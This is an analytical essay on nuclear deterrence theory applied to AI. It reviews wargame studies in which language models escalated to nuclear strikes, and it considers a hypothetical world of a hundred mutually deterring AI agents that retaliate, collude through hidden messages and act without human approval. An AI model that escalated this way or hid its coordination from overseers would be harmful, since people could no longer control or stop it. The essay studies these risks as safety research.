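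GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with a deadline and games without one. It rarely used nuclear weapons when there was no deadline, and it lost to both rivals. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and usually won.

### Threats that rarely worked

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from announcements upward, after which the opponent had another turn. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the tactical threshold. An appendix gives the second figure as 4 out of 28, or 14 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate for these more serious actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 33 per cent, even if the turns were independent.

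Payne concludes that credibility came from demonstrated action, not from possessing an arsenal. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and usually kept to it, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely despite its nuclear superiority. Human players may react the same way. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), people playing China moved more aggressively against an AI-led American team than against a human-led one, apparently because the AI seemed to be minimizing confrontation.

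These results resemble the world Trachtenberg described, where the side with more nerve wins disputes between nuclear states. They weaken Waltz's case less than they seem to, since he also thought nuclear weapons were poor tools for making a rival give way. Most of the scenarios were about disputed territory, minerals or prestige, where he did not expect deterrence to be firm. The 25 per cent figure measures how often nuclear action made an opponent step back, so it leaves out any cases where fear of retaliation kept a model from attacking.

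Payne also argues that escalation can be faster when both sides are credible. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2's game against itself, which also had two highly credible players, ran for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear announcements. Each model played itself only once, so these games are weak evidence about the effect of credibility.

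### A game without a second strike

The rules of the tournament left out most of what Waltz thought would restrain an attacker. The side that acted at the higher rung of the escalation ladder gained territory. An all-out attack led to mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a state that launched alone could win outright, even if its victim still had warheads. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in the first-strike scenario, where the instructions told both models that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate".

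The deadlines also gave cautious players a reason to gamble. In Powell's model of brinkmanship, a player for whom losing is as bad as destruction will run any risk to avoid losing, and Waltz expected the same of Hitler in 1945. GPT-5.2 gave similar reasoning on the last turn of the race for minerals. It wrote that a nuclear strike could invite retaliation, but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

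Waltz also expected that nobody would push a nuclear state that far, and the tournament results fit this expectation less well. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice made a similar mistake and suffered an all-out attack. Waltz's argument requires the stronger side to stop in time, and these models did not, although the scoring gave them little reason to.

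A game's rules can also make deterrence seem to fail when nothing has tested it. *Age of LLM* (2026), a paper on a strategy game with nuclear silos, withdraws an earlier claim that the lack of mutual destruction showed deterrence had failed. Launches were secret, so a losing model had no warning that would prompt it to fire back. No losing model launched as a precaution either.

### Attacking an enemy that cannot retaliate

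Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the possibility of retaliation by giving nuclear weapons to only one of the two sides. Nine models advised the nuclear state on its final move, after nine rounds of escalation that Touchent had written in advance. Launching always guaranteed victory. Touchent did not mention civilians or ethics in the instructions, and told each model that its leaders expected to win. Touchent ran each model 30 times in each situation.

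| Model (English prompts) | Launches when losing | Launches when level | Launches when already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

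Most of these models launched even when they had already won. In a setting like this, restraint would have to come almost entirely from fear of retaliation. The behaviour of the exceptions was not very stable. When Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese, Claude Sonnet's launch rate when already winning fell from 40 per cent to zero. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral consequences, although the prompt did not mention them.

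Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a simpler game in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. An agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, second best if neither attacks, third best in a war where both attack, and worst if it does nothing and is attacked. Across four models, 65 per cent of 80 games ended in war, nearly always in the first round. When the agents could exchange public messages, the share fell to 42.5 per cent. When they knew there would be exactly ten rounds, it rose to 100 per cent.

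With three agents, 81.3 per cent of games ended in war. If all agents were equally likely to attack and decided independently, adding a third would by itself raise the share from 65 to about 79 per cent. Much of the increase may therefore come from having one more possible attacker rather than from greater fear, though the estimate is rough because some models were far more aggressive than others. A surprise attack in this game goes unpunished, so the game represents states with vulnerable weapons, where Waltz would also have expected trouble.

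### One model, three different answers

GPT-5.2 launched in every one of Touchent's English runs and used tactical nuclear weapons in all its deadline games in Payne's tournament. It almost never recommended using nuclear weapons in a third test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

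In the benchmark, the models chose a single recommendation from a fixed list, with no opponent, no score and no history of defeats, but their answers were still unstable. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since real states have different nuclear policies. Answers also changed when only the order of the options differed, which is harder to justify. All five runs of an escalation question gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

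Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came closest to repeating Payne's experiment. Their paper *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear states whose AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players went no further than nuclear demonstrations before finding a way out, and they found one again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, but their result suggests that some of the escalation in other studies came from telling models to win. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear use also tended to stay limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

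Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts models learn from. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This could explain why no model in Payne's games made a concession, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same training produced restraint in other tests. Models may also repeat history without weighing the situation. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events.

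### Human players and newer models

People also escalate in wargames. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American exercise that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The result shocked participants and helped to turn US policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be controlled. Human players, like models, lose nothing when a simulated city is destroyed, so nuclear use in a game is weak evidence of what either would do in a real crisis. We can compare people's behavior in games with decades of real crises in which leaders held back, but no such record exists for language models. Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China game without nuclear options in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but did not collect human answers to their own questions.

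Results for one model may not hold for others of the same generation. Fitoussi (2026) informally tested newer models in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asking them whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker version.

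### Testing Waltz's premise directly

These studies give little reason to assume that language models fear catastrophe as reliably as Waltz thought rulers do. In the tournament, the models mostly avoided all-out war but treated smaller nuclear strikes as ordinary moves, and a deadline or an order to win could remove much of their restraint. The studies do not refute his claim that a few secure weapons deter, because none compared how a model treats an enemy that can retaliate with how it treats one that cannot.

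Touchent's scenario would need only a small change to make this comparison. The weaker side would get ten warheads, and the researcher would tell the model the chance that at least one would survive and destroy a city. If the loss of a city is 100 times the gain from attacking, an actor as cautious as Waltz assumed should stop attacking once that chance passes about 1 per cent. A model that still attacked at 20 per cent would be strong evidence against extending his argument to AI. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with different goals, deadlines and languages, and let the model choose its moves freely as well as from a menu. League and Dawson propose a similar experiment, using one fixed version of a model and a few hundred runs.

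A small set of games can easily miss a rare launch. A model that launches in 1 per cent of crises has an 81 per cent chance of getting through 21 games without launching. It would take about 300 games to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it launch at least once. Human players should face the same scenarios, and each new generation of models would need to be tested again.

Making the loss matter to the model is harder. One way could be to run a long series of games in which points carry over and a nuclear strike on a player's cities erases all the points it has earned. A model that protected its points would show that it can follow Waltz's reasoning when the rules reward caution, but it might behave differently outside a game.

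## Whether many AI agents with secure retaliatory capacity would be stable

Testing one model against one enemy would not show what happens when there are many agents. A hypothetical case has a hundred AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals over long periods without a person approving each step. Each controls resources that others could use, such as money, computing power and access to other systems. Each also has the equivalent of a small nuclear second-strike force, because it could seriously damage an attacker even after being attacked, for instance by wiping the attacker's data or disabling the computers the attacker runs on.

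This thought experiment is about AI agents that deter one another. Governments threatening each other over AI projects is a different and more familiar problem, because people make the threats and states suffer the consequences. No population of mutually deterring AI agents exists, so we can only infer how one would behave from the behaviour of nuclear states and from what we know about AI systems. The nuclear record is a limited guide even for states, because the Cold War had only two main rivals.

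### Deterrence among more than two nuclear states

Waltz expected the world to have "ten or twelve or eighteen" nuclear states someday, and he saw an advantage in this. In 1981 the Soviet Union had to consider China, and it had to worry that a move in Europe might lead Britain or France to retaliate and perhaps set off American forces. Waltz thought such worries "complicate calculations and strengthen deterrence", because an attacker who does not know who will retaliate has more to fear.

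The same essay gives a much gloomier account of a world with several great powers. Three or more of them cannot draw fixed lines between friends and enemies, so each is unsure how strong the other side will be. They are also less sure who threatens whom, who should respond, and which interests are vital. Waltz avoided a contradiction by arguing that new nuclear states would not become great powers, because that also takes economic and political strength. He also thought that allies could not combine their small arsenals, because using them could be suicidal and no state would leave that decision to an ally.

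Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, uses part of this reasoning to argue against Waltz's school. Realists accept that systems with several powers are more prone to war than systems with two, especially if the powers are unequal, so they cannot assume that what worked between two superpowers will work among many nuclear rivals.

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge weighs both effects in her chapter of Narang and Sagan's book. She adds that a third state gives two rivals another reason for caution, because the bystander may end up the winner. Suppose states A, B and C have 25 weapons each, and a war between A and B leaves A with ten and B with two. Without C, A would have come out ahead. But C still has 25, more than twice A and B's combined total, and may be able to coerce both.

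In the early 1970s, American planners wanted the option of striking China during a war with the Soviet Union, so that China would not emerge as the dominant nuclear power. The prospect of leaving a strong bystander, C, should discourage A and B from fighting. It also gives C a reason to provoke a war between them, a danger that the American strategist Henry Rowen called catalytic nuclear war. And if A plans to strike C as a precaution, neutrality will not protect C.

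Weapons built against one rival can also alarm another. Talmadge describes a chain that runs from the United States to Pakistan. The United States cites China's build-up as a reason to improve its ability to destroy enemy missiles, and China builds more missiles partly because of that ability. India responds to China's growing force by improving its own, which also makes it easier for India to attack Pakistan's weapons and so gives Pakistan a reason to build more. India may then respond to Pakistan, and China to India. She calls this a simplified sketch, since domestic politics also drives these programmes, but arsenals can keep growing in this way even when each government is acting defensively.

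When two crises overlap, a state can misread a signal about one as a signal about the other. In the autumn of 1969, the Soviet Union was threatening China's nuclear sites when President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert. Talmadge explains that Nixon wanted to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to settle the war, a purpose unrelated to China. Soviet leaders noticed the alert but apparently did not connect it with Vietnam, and they may have taken it as a warning to leave China alone.

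Chinese leaders wrongly believed that Washington was backing Moscow, and they put their own nuclear forces on alert. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, learned of the alert but did not know whether China was reacting to the United States or to the Soviet Union. The misunderstandings may, by luck, have made the Soviet Union more cautious. If Moscow had concluded that Washington and Beijing were preparing to attack together, the same alert could have made matters much worse.

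Talmadge is more pessimistic than optimistic about a world with many nuclear rivals. States already had very strong reasons to avoid nuclear war when there were only two rivals, so adding more can make them only slightly more cautious, while creating many more ways for them to misunderstand one another.

### Pairs, accidents and bystanders

Among n actors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible rivalries grows much faster than the number of actors. The table covers today's nine nuclear states, the eighteen at the top of Waltz's range, and the hundred agents. The last column is based on a purely illustrative 0.1 per cent chance per year, for each actor, of an accident in which its weapons go off without a valid decision.

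| Actors | Pairs | Period | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 50 years | 36% |
| 18 | 153 | 50 years | 59% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10 years | 63% |

Counting pairs of actors is one way to test Waltz's claim that extra powers strengthen deterrence. Going from nine actors to eighteen multiplies the number of pairs by a little over four, so the total risk of deliberate war falls only if the risk for each pair drops by more than three-quarters. Going from nine to a hundred, it would have to drop by more than 99 per cent. Most pairs of states have nothing to fight about, so the real increase in risk would be smaller. Agents that compete for the same customers or computing power might have more quarrels than states on different continents.

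Accidents depend on the number of actors, not the number of pairs. With n actors, a yearly risk p for each and t years, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t).

Sagan has to be right only once, as a remark on Arms Control Wonk put it, and the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of agents and the time they spend armed. A hundred agents accumulate a thousand agent-years in a decade, more than the nine hundred state-years that eighteen states accumulate in half a century.

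The formula assumes that accidents are independent. Suppose instead that all hundred agents run the same software, and that every accident comes from a fault that makes them all fail at once. Each agent's yearly risk is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of any accident in ten years falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. The average number of failures is still one per decade, but a society that could cope with one rogue agent might not survive a hundred at once.

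A mixture of shared and independent risk is more realistic and harder to notice. If half of each agent's risk comes from the shared fault, then over ten years there is about a 40 per cent chance of at least one accident and a 0.5 per cent chance that all the agents fail at once. Nearly every accident would involve a single agent, so people judging from experience would tend to think that accidents are always small.

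Bystanders create a similar problem. Suppose each one has a 2 per cent chance of joining in against the attacker after any attack. The chance that at least one does so is 13 per cent among nine actors and 86 per cent among a hundred. Most of that increase adds no deterrence, although it seems to support Waltz. An attacker who would lose 100 times what it could gain is already deterred when the chance of retaliation reaches about 1 per cent.

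The same 2 per cent also determines how far a war spreads, so a level of readiness that is safe in a small group can be disastrous in a large one. Among nine actors, an attack draws in 0.14 others on average, and the fighting usually stops there. Among a hundred, it draws in about two, each of which may draw in about two more. Unless the chain dies out early, it typically involves about four-fifths of the actors.

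### Waltz's premises applied to AI agents

Waltz argues that rulers hold back because they want "a country that they can continue to rule". An AI agent may have nothing comparable to lose if other copies of it exist. If it can restore itself from a backup, and would lose only as much from retaliation as it hoped to gain by attacking, the chance of retaliation needed to deter it rises from about 1 per cent to 50 per cent. A defender would do better to threaten things the attacker cannot copy, such as its chips, its money, its permissions or the trust of those who deal with it.

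Whether such losses matter also depends on the agent's goals. An agent that has a single task and won't need its resources afterwards may have as little reason for restraint near the end of that task as Hitler had in 1945. Consistent with this, deadlines made some models more aggressive in the simulated crises. The agent's owner may be easier to deter, because a company can lose its property and its managers can go to prison. But this helps only if the owner can stop the agent in time.

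Copies are more useful to a defender, since a file is far easier to hide than a warhead. But a stored copy cannot retaliate until it runs somewhere, which takes chips, electricity and a network connection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that few companies can make the chips for the most advanced AI, and that most of the computing power is in large data centres.

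This dependence can undo the benefit of having many backups. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten copies, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives, the same as for ten hidden warheads facing those odds. If all ten copies can run only in the data centres of two companies, and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each company, the chance of a survivor falls to 19 per cent. If all the copies also rely on one program, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding a fatal flaw in it, the chance is at most 10 per cent. Making a thousand copies would not change the last two figures.

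Agents may also be able to combine their forces, which Waltz thought nuclear states could not do. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance of destroying each of an agent's ten copies has about one chance in a thousand of destroying them all. If five such attackers act together, and their chances are independent, the chance of destroying each copy rises to 97 per cent and the chance of destroying all ten to 73 per cent. Agents that are copies of the same model might find it easy to cooperate this way. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that agents could collude through hidden messages that look like ordinary traffic, even to someone who can read all of it. A hundred agents might then behave more like three or four rival blocs, with the uncertainty about alignments that Waltz disliked.

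A defender also has to know whom to punish. Waltz argued that a state planning an anonymous nuclear attack could never be sure of staying anonymous. He even thought a weak nuclear state would have to be careful, because it might be blamed for someone else's attack. Talmadge is less confident about cyberattacks. She asks whether a future nuclear-armed Saudi Arabia could tell an Iranian attack on its command system from an Israeli one.

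Attribution also becomes harder as the number of suspects grows. Suppose a forensic test matches the real attacker 95 per cent of the time and wrongly matches each innocent party 1 per cent of the time, and that all suspects are equally likely to be guilty. Among nine actors, 93 per cent of matches point to the real attacker. Among a hundred, only 49 per cent do, because the test could wrongly match any of 98 innocent agents. An agent in the larger group that retaliates after every match will hit an innocent party about half the time. If it waits for better evidence, careful attackers may escape retaliation. A third party could also plant false evidence and start the kind of catalytic war that Rowen described.

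Nuclear deterrence is most reliable where everyone agrees about what belongs to whom. Waltz believed that nuclear weapons push states to reach such agreement without fighting. Agents have no borders, and many of the things they might contest, such as market share or time on a shared computer, change hands constantly. An owner can also change an agent's priorities with a single instruction, so rivals may not know which losses it would fight over. Agents might do better than states in one respect, because contracts and access records can define property more exactly than any border through Kashmir, as long as the agents accept them.

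The premise that weapons spread slowly is probably the one that agents satisfy least. States have acquired nuclear weapons at a rate of no more than one every five years, which gave newcomers and their neighbours time to adjust. A company can release a hundred agents in a day, and all of them would be new at once. Agents could make up for some of this by learning faster, since developers can train a new agent on every past crisis. But the next version may behave differently, so what rivals have learned about the old one may no longer apply.

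### Sagan's objections applied to AI agents

Sagan looked for faults that could disable several safeguards at once, and identical models are an obvious source of them. If one agent misreads a harmless event as an attack, its copies will probably misread it too. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, because failures spread as the agents interact. They say a poisoned model update or a phishing attack on a developer could put a whole system at risk. Because they look ahead to threats that few people have yet observed, their work shows what could go wrong but not how often.

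Agents that respond at software speed would be tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. During the Tampa alarm, officers could wait a few minutes to see whether the missile landed. If each agent responds to an attack within a second, five or six agents could retaliate in turn before a person has read the first alert. An agent that can retaliate without human approval has predelegated authority, with the dangers Sagan saw in Saddam Hussein's orders. But if an agent must ask a person first, an attacker can prevent retaliation by cutting the connection between them.

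Secure forces would make the agents' speed less dangerous. Wohlstetter argued that a government whose weapons will survive an attack can safely wait before responding, and an agent with secure backups could do the same. A rule requiring agents to wait an hour before retaliating would put such an agent at little disadvantage and give people time to find a mistake. An agent whose copies all depend on one data centre could not safely accept that rule. Waltz's concern for survivability and Sagan's concern about accidents therefore both support a delay, but it works only if the agents can trust their backups.

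The developers and operators of AI agents are organizations of the kind Sagan studied. Developers want to release products early and operators want to keep them running, so both may resist safeguards that slow an agent down. Neither has much reason to publicize a near miss. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband a team responsible for the safety of highly capable AI as evidence that companies trade safety for speed. One such decision is weak evidence about how a company would run agents that can retaliate, but it involves the kind of conflict between goals that Sagan found in Strategic Air Command.

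Software organizations have some advantages over missile crews. An operator can put the same agent through thousands of simulated crises, record every error and correct all the copies overnight. High-reliability theory requires this sort of learning. But the same update channel can also deliver a mistake or an attacker's code to every copy. An operator could limit the damage by updating a few agents at a time, though the others would keep the old fault for longer.

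### Mutual sabotage of AI projects

States have their own reasons to threaten one another over superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government might fear that a rival would use such a system to dominate everyone else, or would lose control of it and harm everyone. In "Superintelligence Strategy," Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to prevent either outcome by sabotaging any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

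"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Next are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks on the buildings, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, states already face this situation because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers could still get in.

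Waltz's deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack, but mutual sabotage works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. That treaty left cities exposed but still allowed each side to protect its missiles from attack.

Sabotage also removes the capability that the attacker fears, so it is closer to Israel's bombing of Osirak than to retaliation. Past attacks of this kind suggest that the effects may not last. Bombing did not remove Iran's expertise or, apparently, its uranium, and an attack on a data centre might leave copies of the model and the researchers' ideas intact. The attacker would then have to strike again, as Waltz warned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among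 the catastrophic risks of an AI race, although they accept that carefully designed deterrence might help to prevent one.

Secrecy is another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training a model is unpredictable even without interference, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. A government may therefore mistake a chance failure for sabotage, or fail to notice real sabotage. A threat deters only if the target knows about it, but a government that reveals how it would get into a rival's computers helps the rival block the attack.

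Having more rivals makes a mistaken attack more likely. In this scheme a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. Suppose each rival independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. The chance of a mistaken attack is then 5 per cent with one rival and 34 per cent with eight. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce such errors through inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a data centre without revealing its secrets. They also want large data centres built far from cities. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

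The case for deterrence by sabotage is strongest while advanced AI needs huge, visible data centres. If developers learn to train dangerous systems on less hardware spread over many sites, saboteurs will struggle to find their targets, as pilots did when they hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991.

### A race that offers no second strike

Tan argues that nuclear deterrence does not carry over to the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do all human cognitive work. The threat of retaliation can make a nuclear attacker wait, but in Tan's model of an AI race, waiting does not protect a competitor, because a rival who deploys first either wins everything or causes a catastrophe that harms both.

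The model has two players. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the AI is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player and I the cost of deployment. If the loser gets nothing, the player who deploys first can expect

π × V − (1 − π) × D − I,

and the player who waits can expect

−(1 − π) × D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever π × V is greater than I, however terrible the catastrophe would be. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a player who waits keeps the peace, which counts as zero. If π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, attack pays only when

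π × V − (1 − π) × D − I > 0.

Suppose that π is one half, I is 1 and D is 100. A player in the AI race deploys if the prize is worth more than 2, while a nuclear state attacks only if the prize is worth more than 102. Doubling D raises the nuclear threshold to 202 but leaves the AI threshold at 2. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, where players deploy even though they expect a loss, the "suicide region".

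The comparison is clear, but the result comes from what the model assumes about the rival. It takes for granted that if one player waits, the other will deploy. Let r be the probability that this happens. The first player should then deploy only if

π × V − I > (1 − r) × (1 − π) × D.

With r at 100 per cent, the threshold is 2, as before. At 90 per cent it is 12, and at 50 per cent it is 52. Even a small chance that the rival will hold back makes the severity of a catastrophe matter again.

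Tan discusses a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from an AI catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, and that once a race is under way each side expects the other to accelerate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a government can be certain its rival will accelerate. They point out that the government's own behaviour influences whether the rival races, so on this view r depends partly on policy, and racing raises it.

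They also question whether the winner would dominate the loser completely. A country that came second would still have its nuclear weapons. It would lose its second strike only if the winner's AI could find nearly all of them, intercept them or prevent the country from firing them. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish AI that would bring great military advantages but leave nuclear deterrence intact from AI that would give one state a monopoly of power. Tan's argument needs the second kind. Hunting mobile launchers has proved very hard so far, but nobody knows what a far more capable AI could do.

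Tan proposes reducing the incentive to be first by making developers liable for the harm they cause, or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. On the figures above, however, the loser would have to receive about 49.5 per cent of the prize to eliminate the suicide region in the model. With a smaller share, going first can still be better than following even when both players expect to lose.

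Good intentions can also speed up the race. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, and is sure the rival will deploy if it doesn't. With D at 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by 10. Since the deployment cost is only 1, it would prefer to deploy even if winning were worth nothing.

Something similar could happen among the hundred agents. If one became able to disable the others before they could respond, the others would no longer have second-strike forces, whatever backups they had kept. They would therefore have a reason to attack any agent that seemed close to gaining that ability, as governments have attacked nuclear programmes before they produced a bomb.

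### Conditions for stability and for failure

The agents would be most likely to leave one another alone if attackers risked losing things they could not restore, and if no single fault could disable many defenders. Defenders would also need time to identify an attacker before responding. On the earlier figures, each bystander's chance of joining a fight would have to stay below about 1 per cent for an attack to draw in fewer than one other agent on average. A hundred agents would each need an accident risk of 0.009 per cent to match the combined risk of nine states at 0.1 per cent each.

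A hundred copies of one or two models would be especially dangerous if they ran in the same few data centres, answered attacks within seconds and worked towards deadlines. They could look stable for years, because shared faults are rare and each agent's threat to retaliate would look credible. But one bad update could make all the agents attack, or leave them all defenceless against an outsider. Using different models and suppliers would reduce this danger but make small accidents more frequent, and each accident could start a chain of retaliation unless the agents were slow to respond.

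For states, much depends on whether each can check what the others are doing. In *Part III*, the last of a series of reports on AI chips with built-in safeguards, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how a chip is used or block forbidden uses. If two blocs did not trust each other, each could build its own processor into the same device, which would shut down whenever the two disagreed. This would protect against a hidden flaw in either design, but a saboteur who corrupted one processor could switch off the whole device, a version of the always/never dilemma.

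Aarne and Petrie also suggest giving each bloc the power to disable much of the others' AI computing capacity by withholding a licence. They describe this as a less explosive variant of mutual sabotage. No bloc's capacity would be secure in Waltz's sense, but a mistaken shutdown would cause delay and expense instead of destroying a data centre, and the blocs could reverse it. They expect lagging states to want such a guarantee early, while those states still have enough military and economic strength to bargain for it. The leading states would give up a large advantage, so they would probably agree only if they feared sabotage or war more than they valued their lead.

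These controls would work less well in the thought experiment. Aarne and Petrie aim them at the most powerful chips and expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to remain available. That may be tolerable if the danger comes from a few giant systems, but a hundred modest agents might need so little hardware that many could operate outside the controls.
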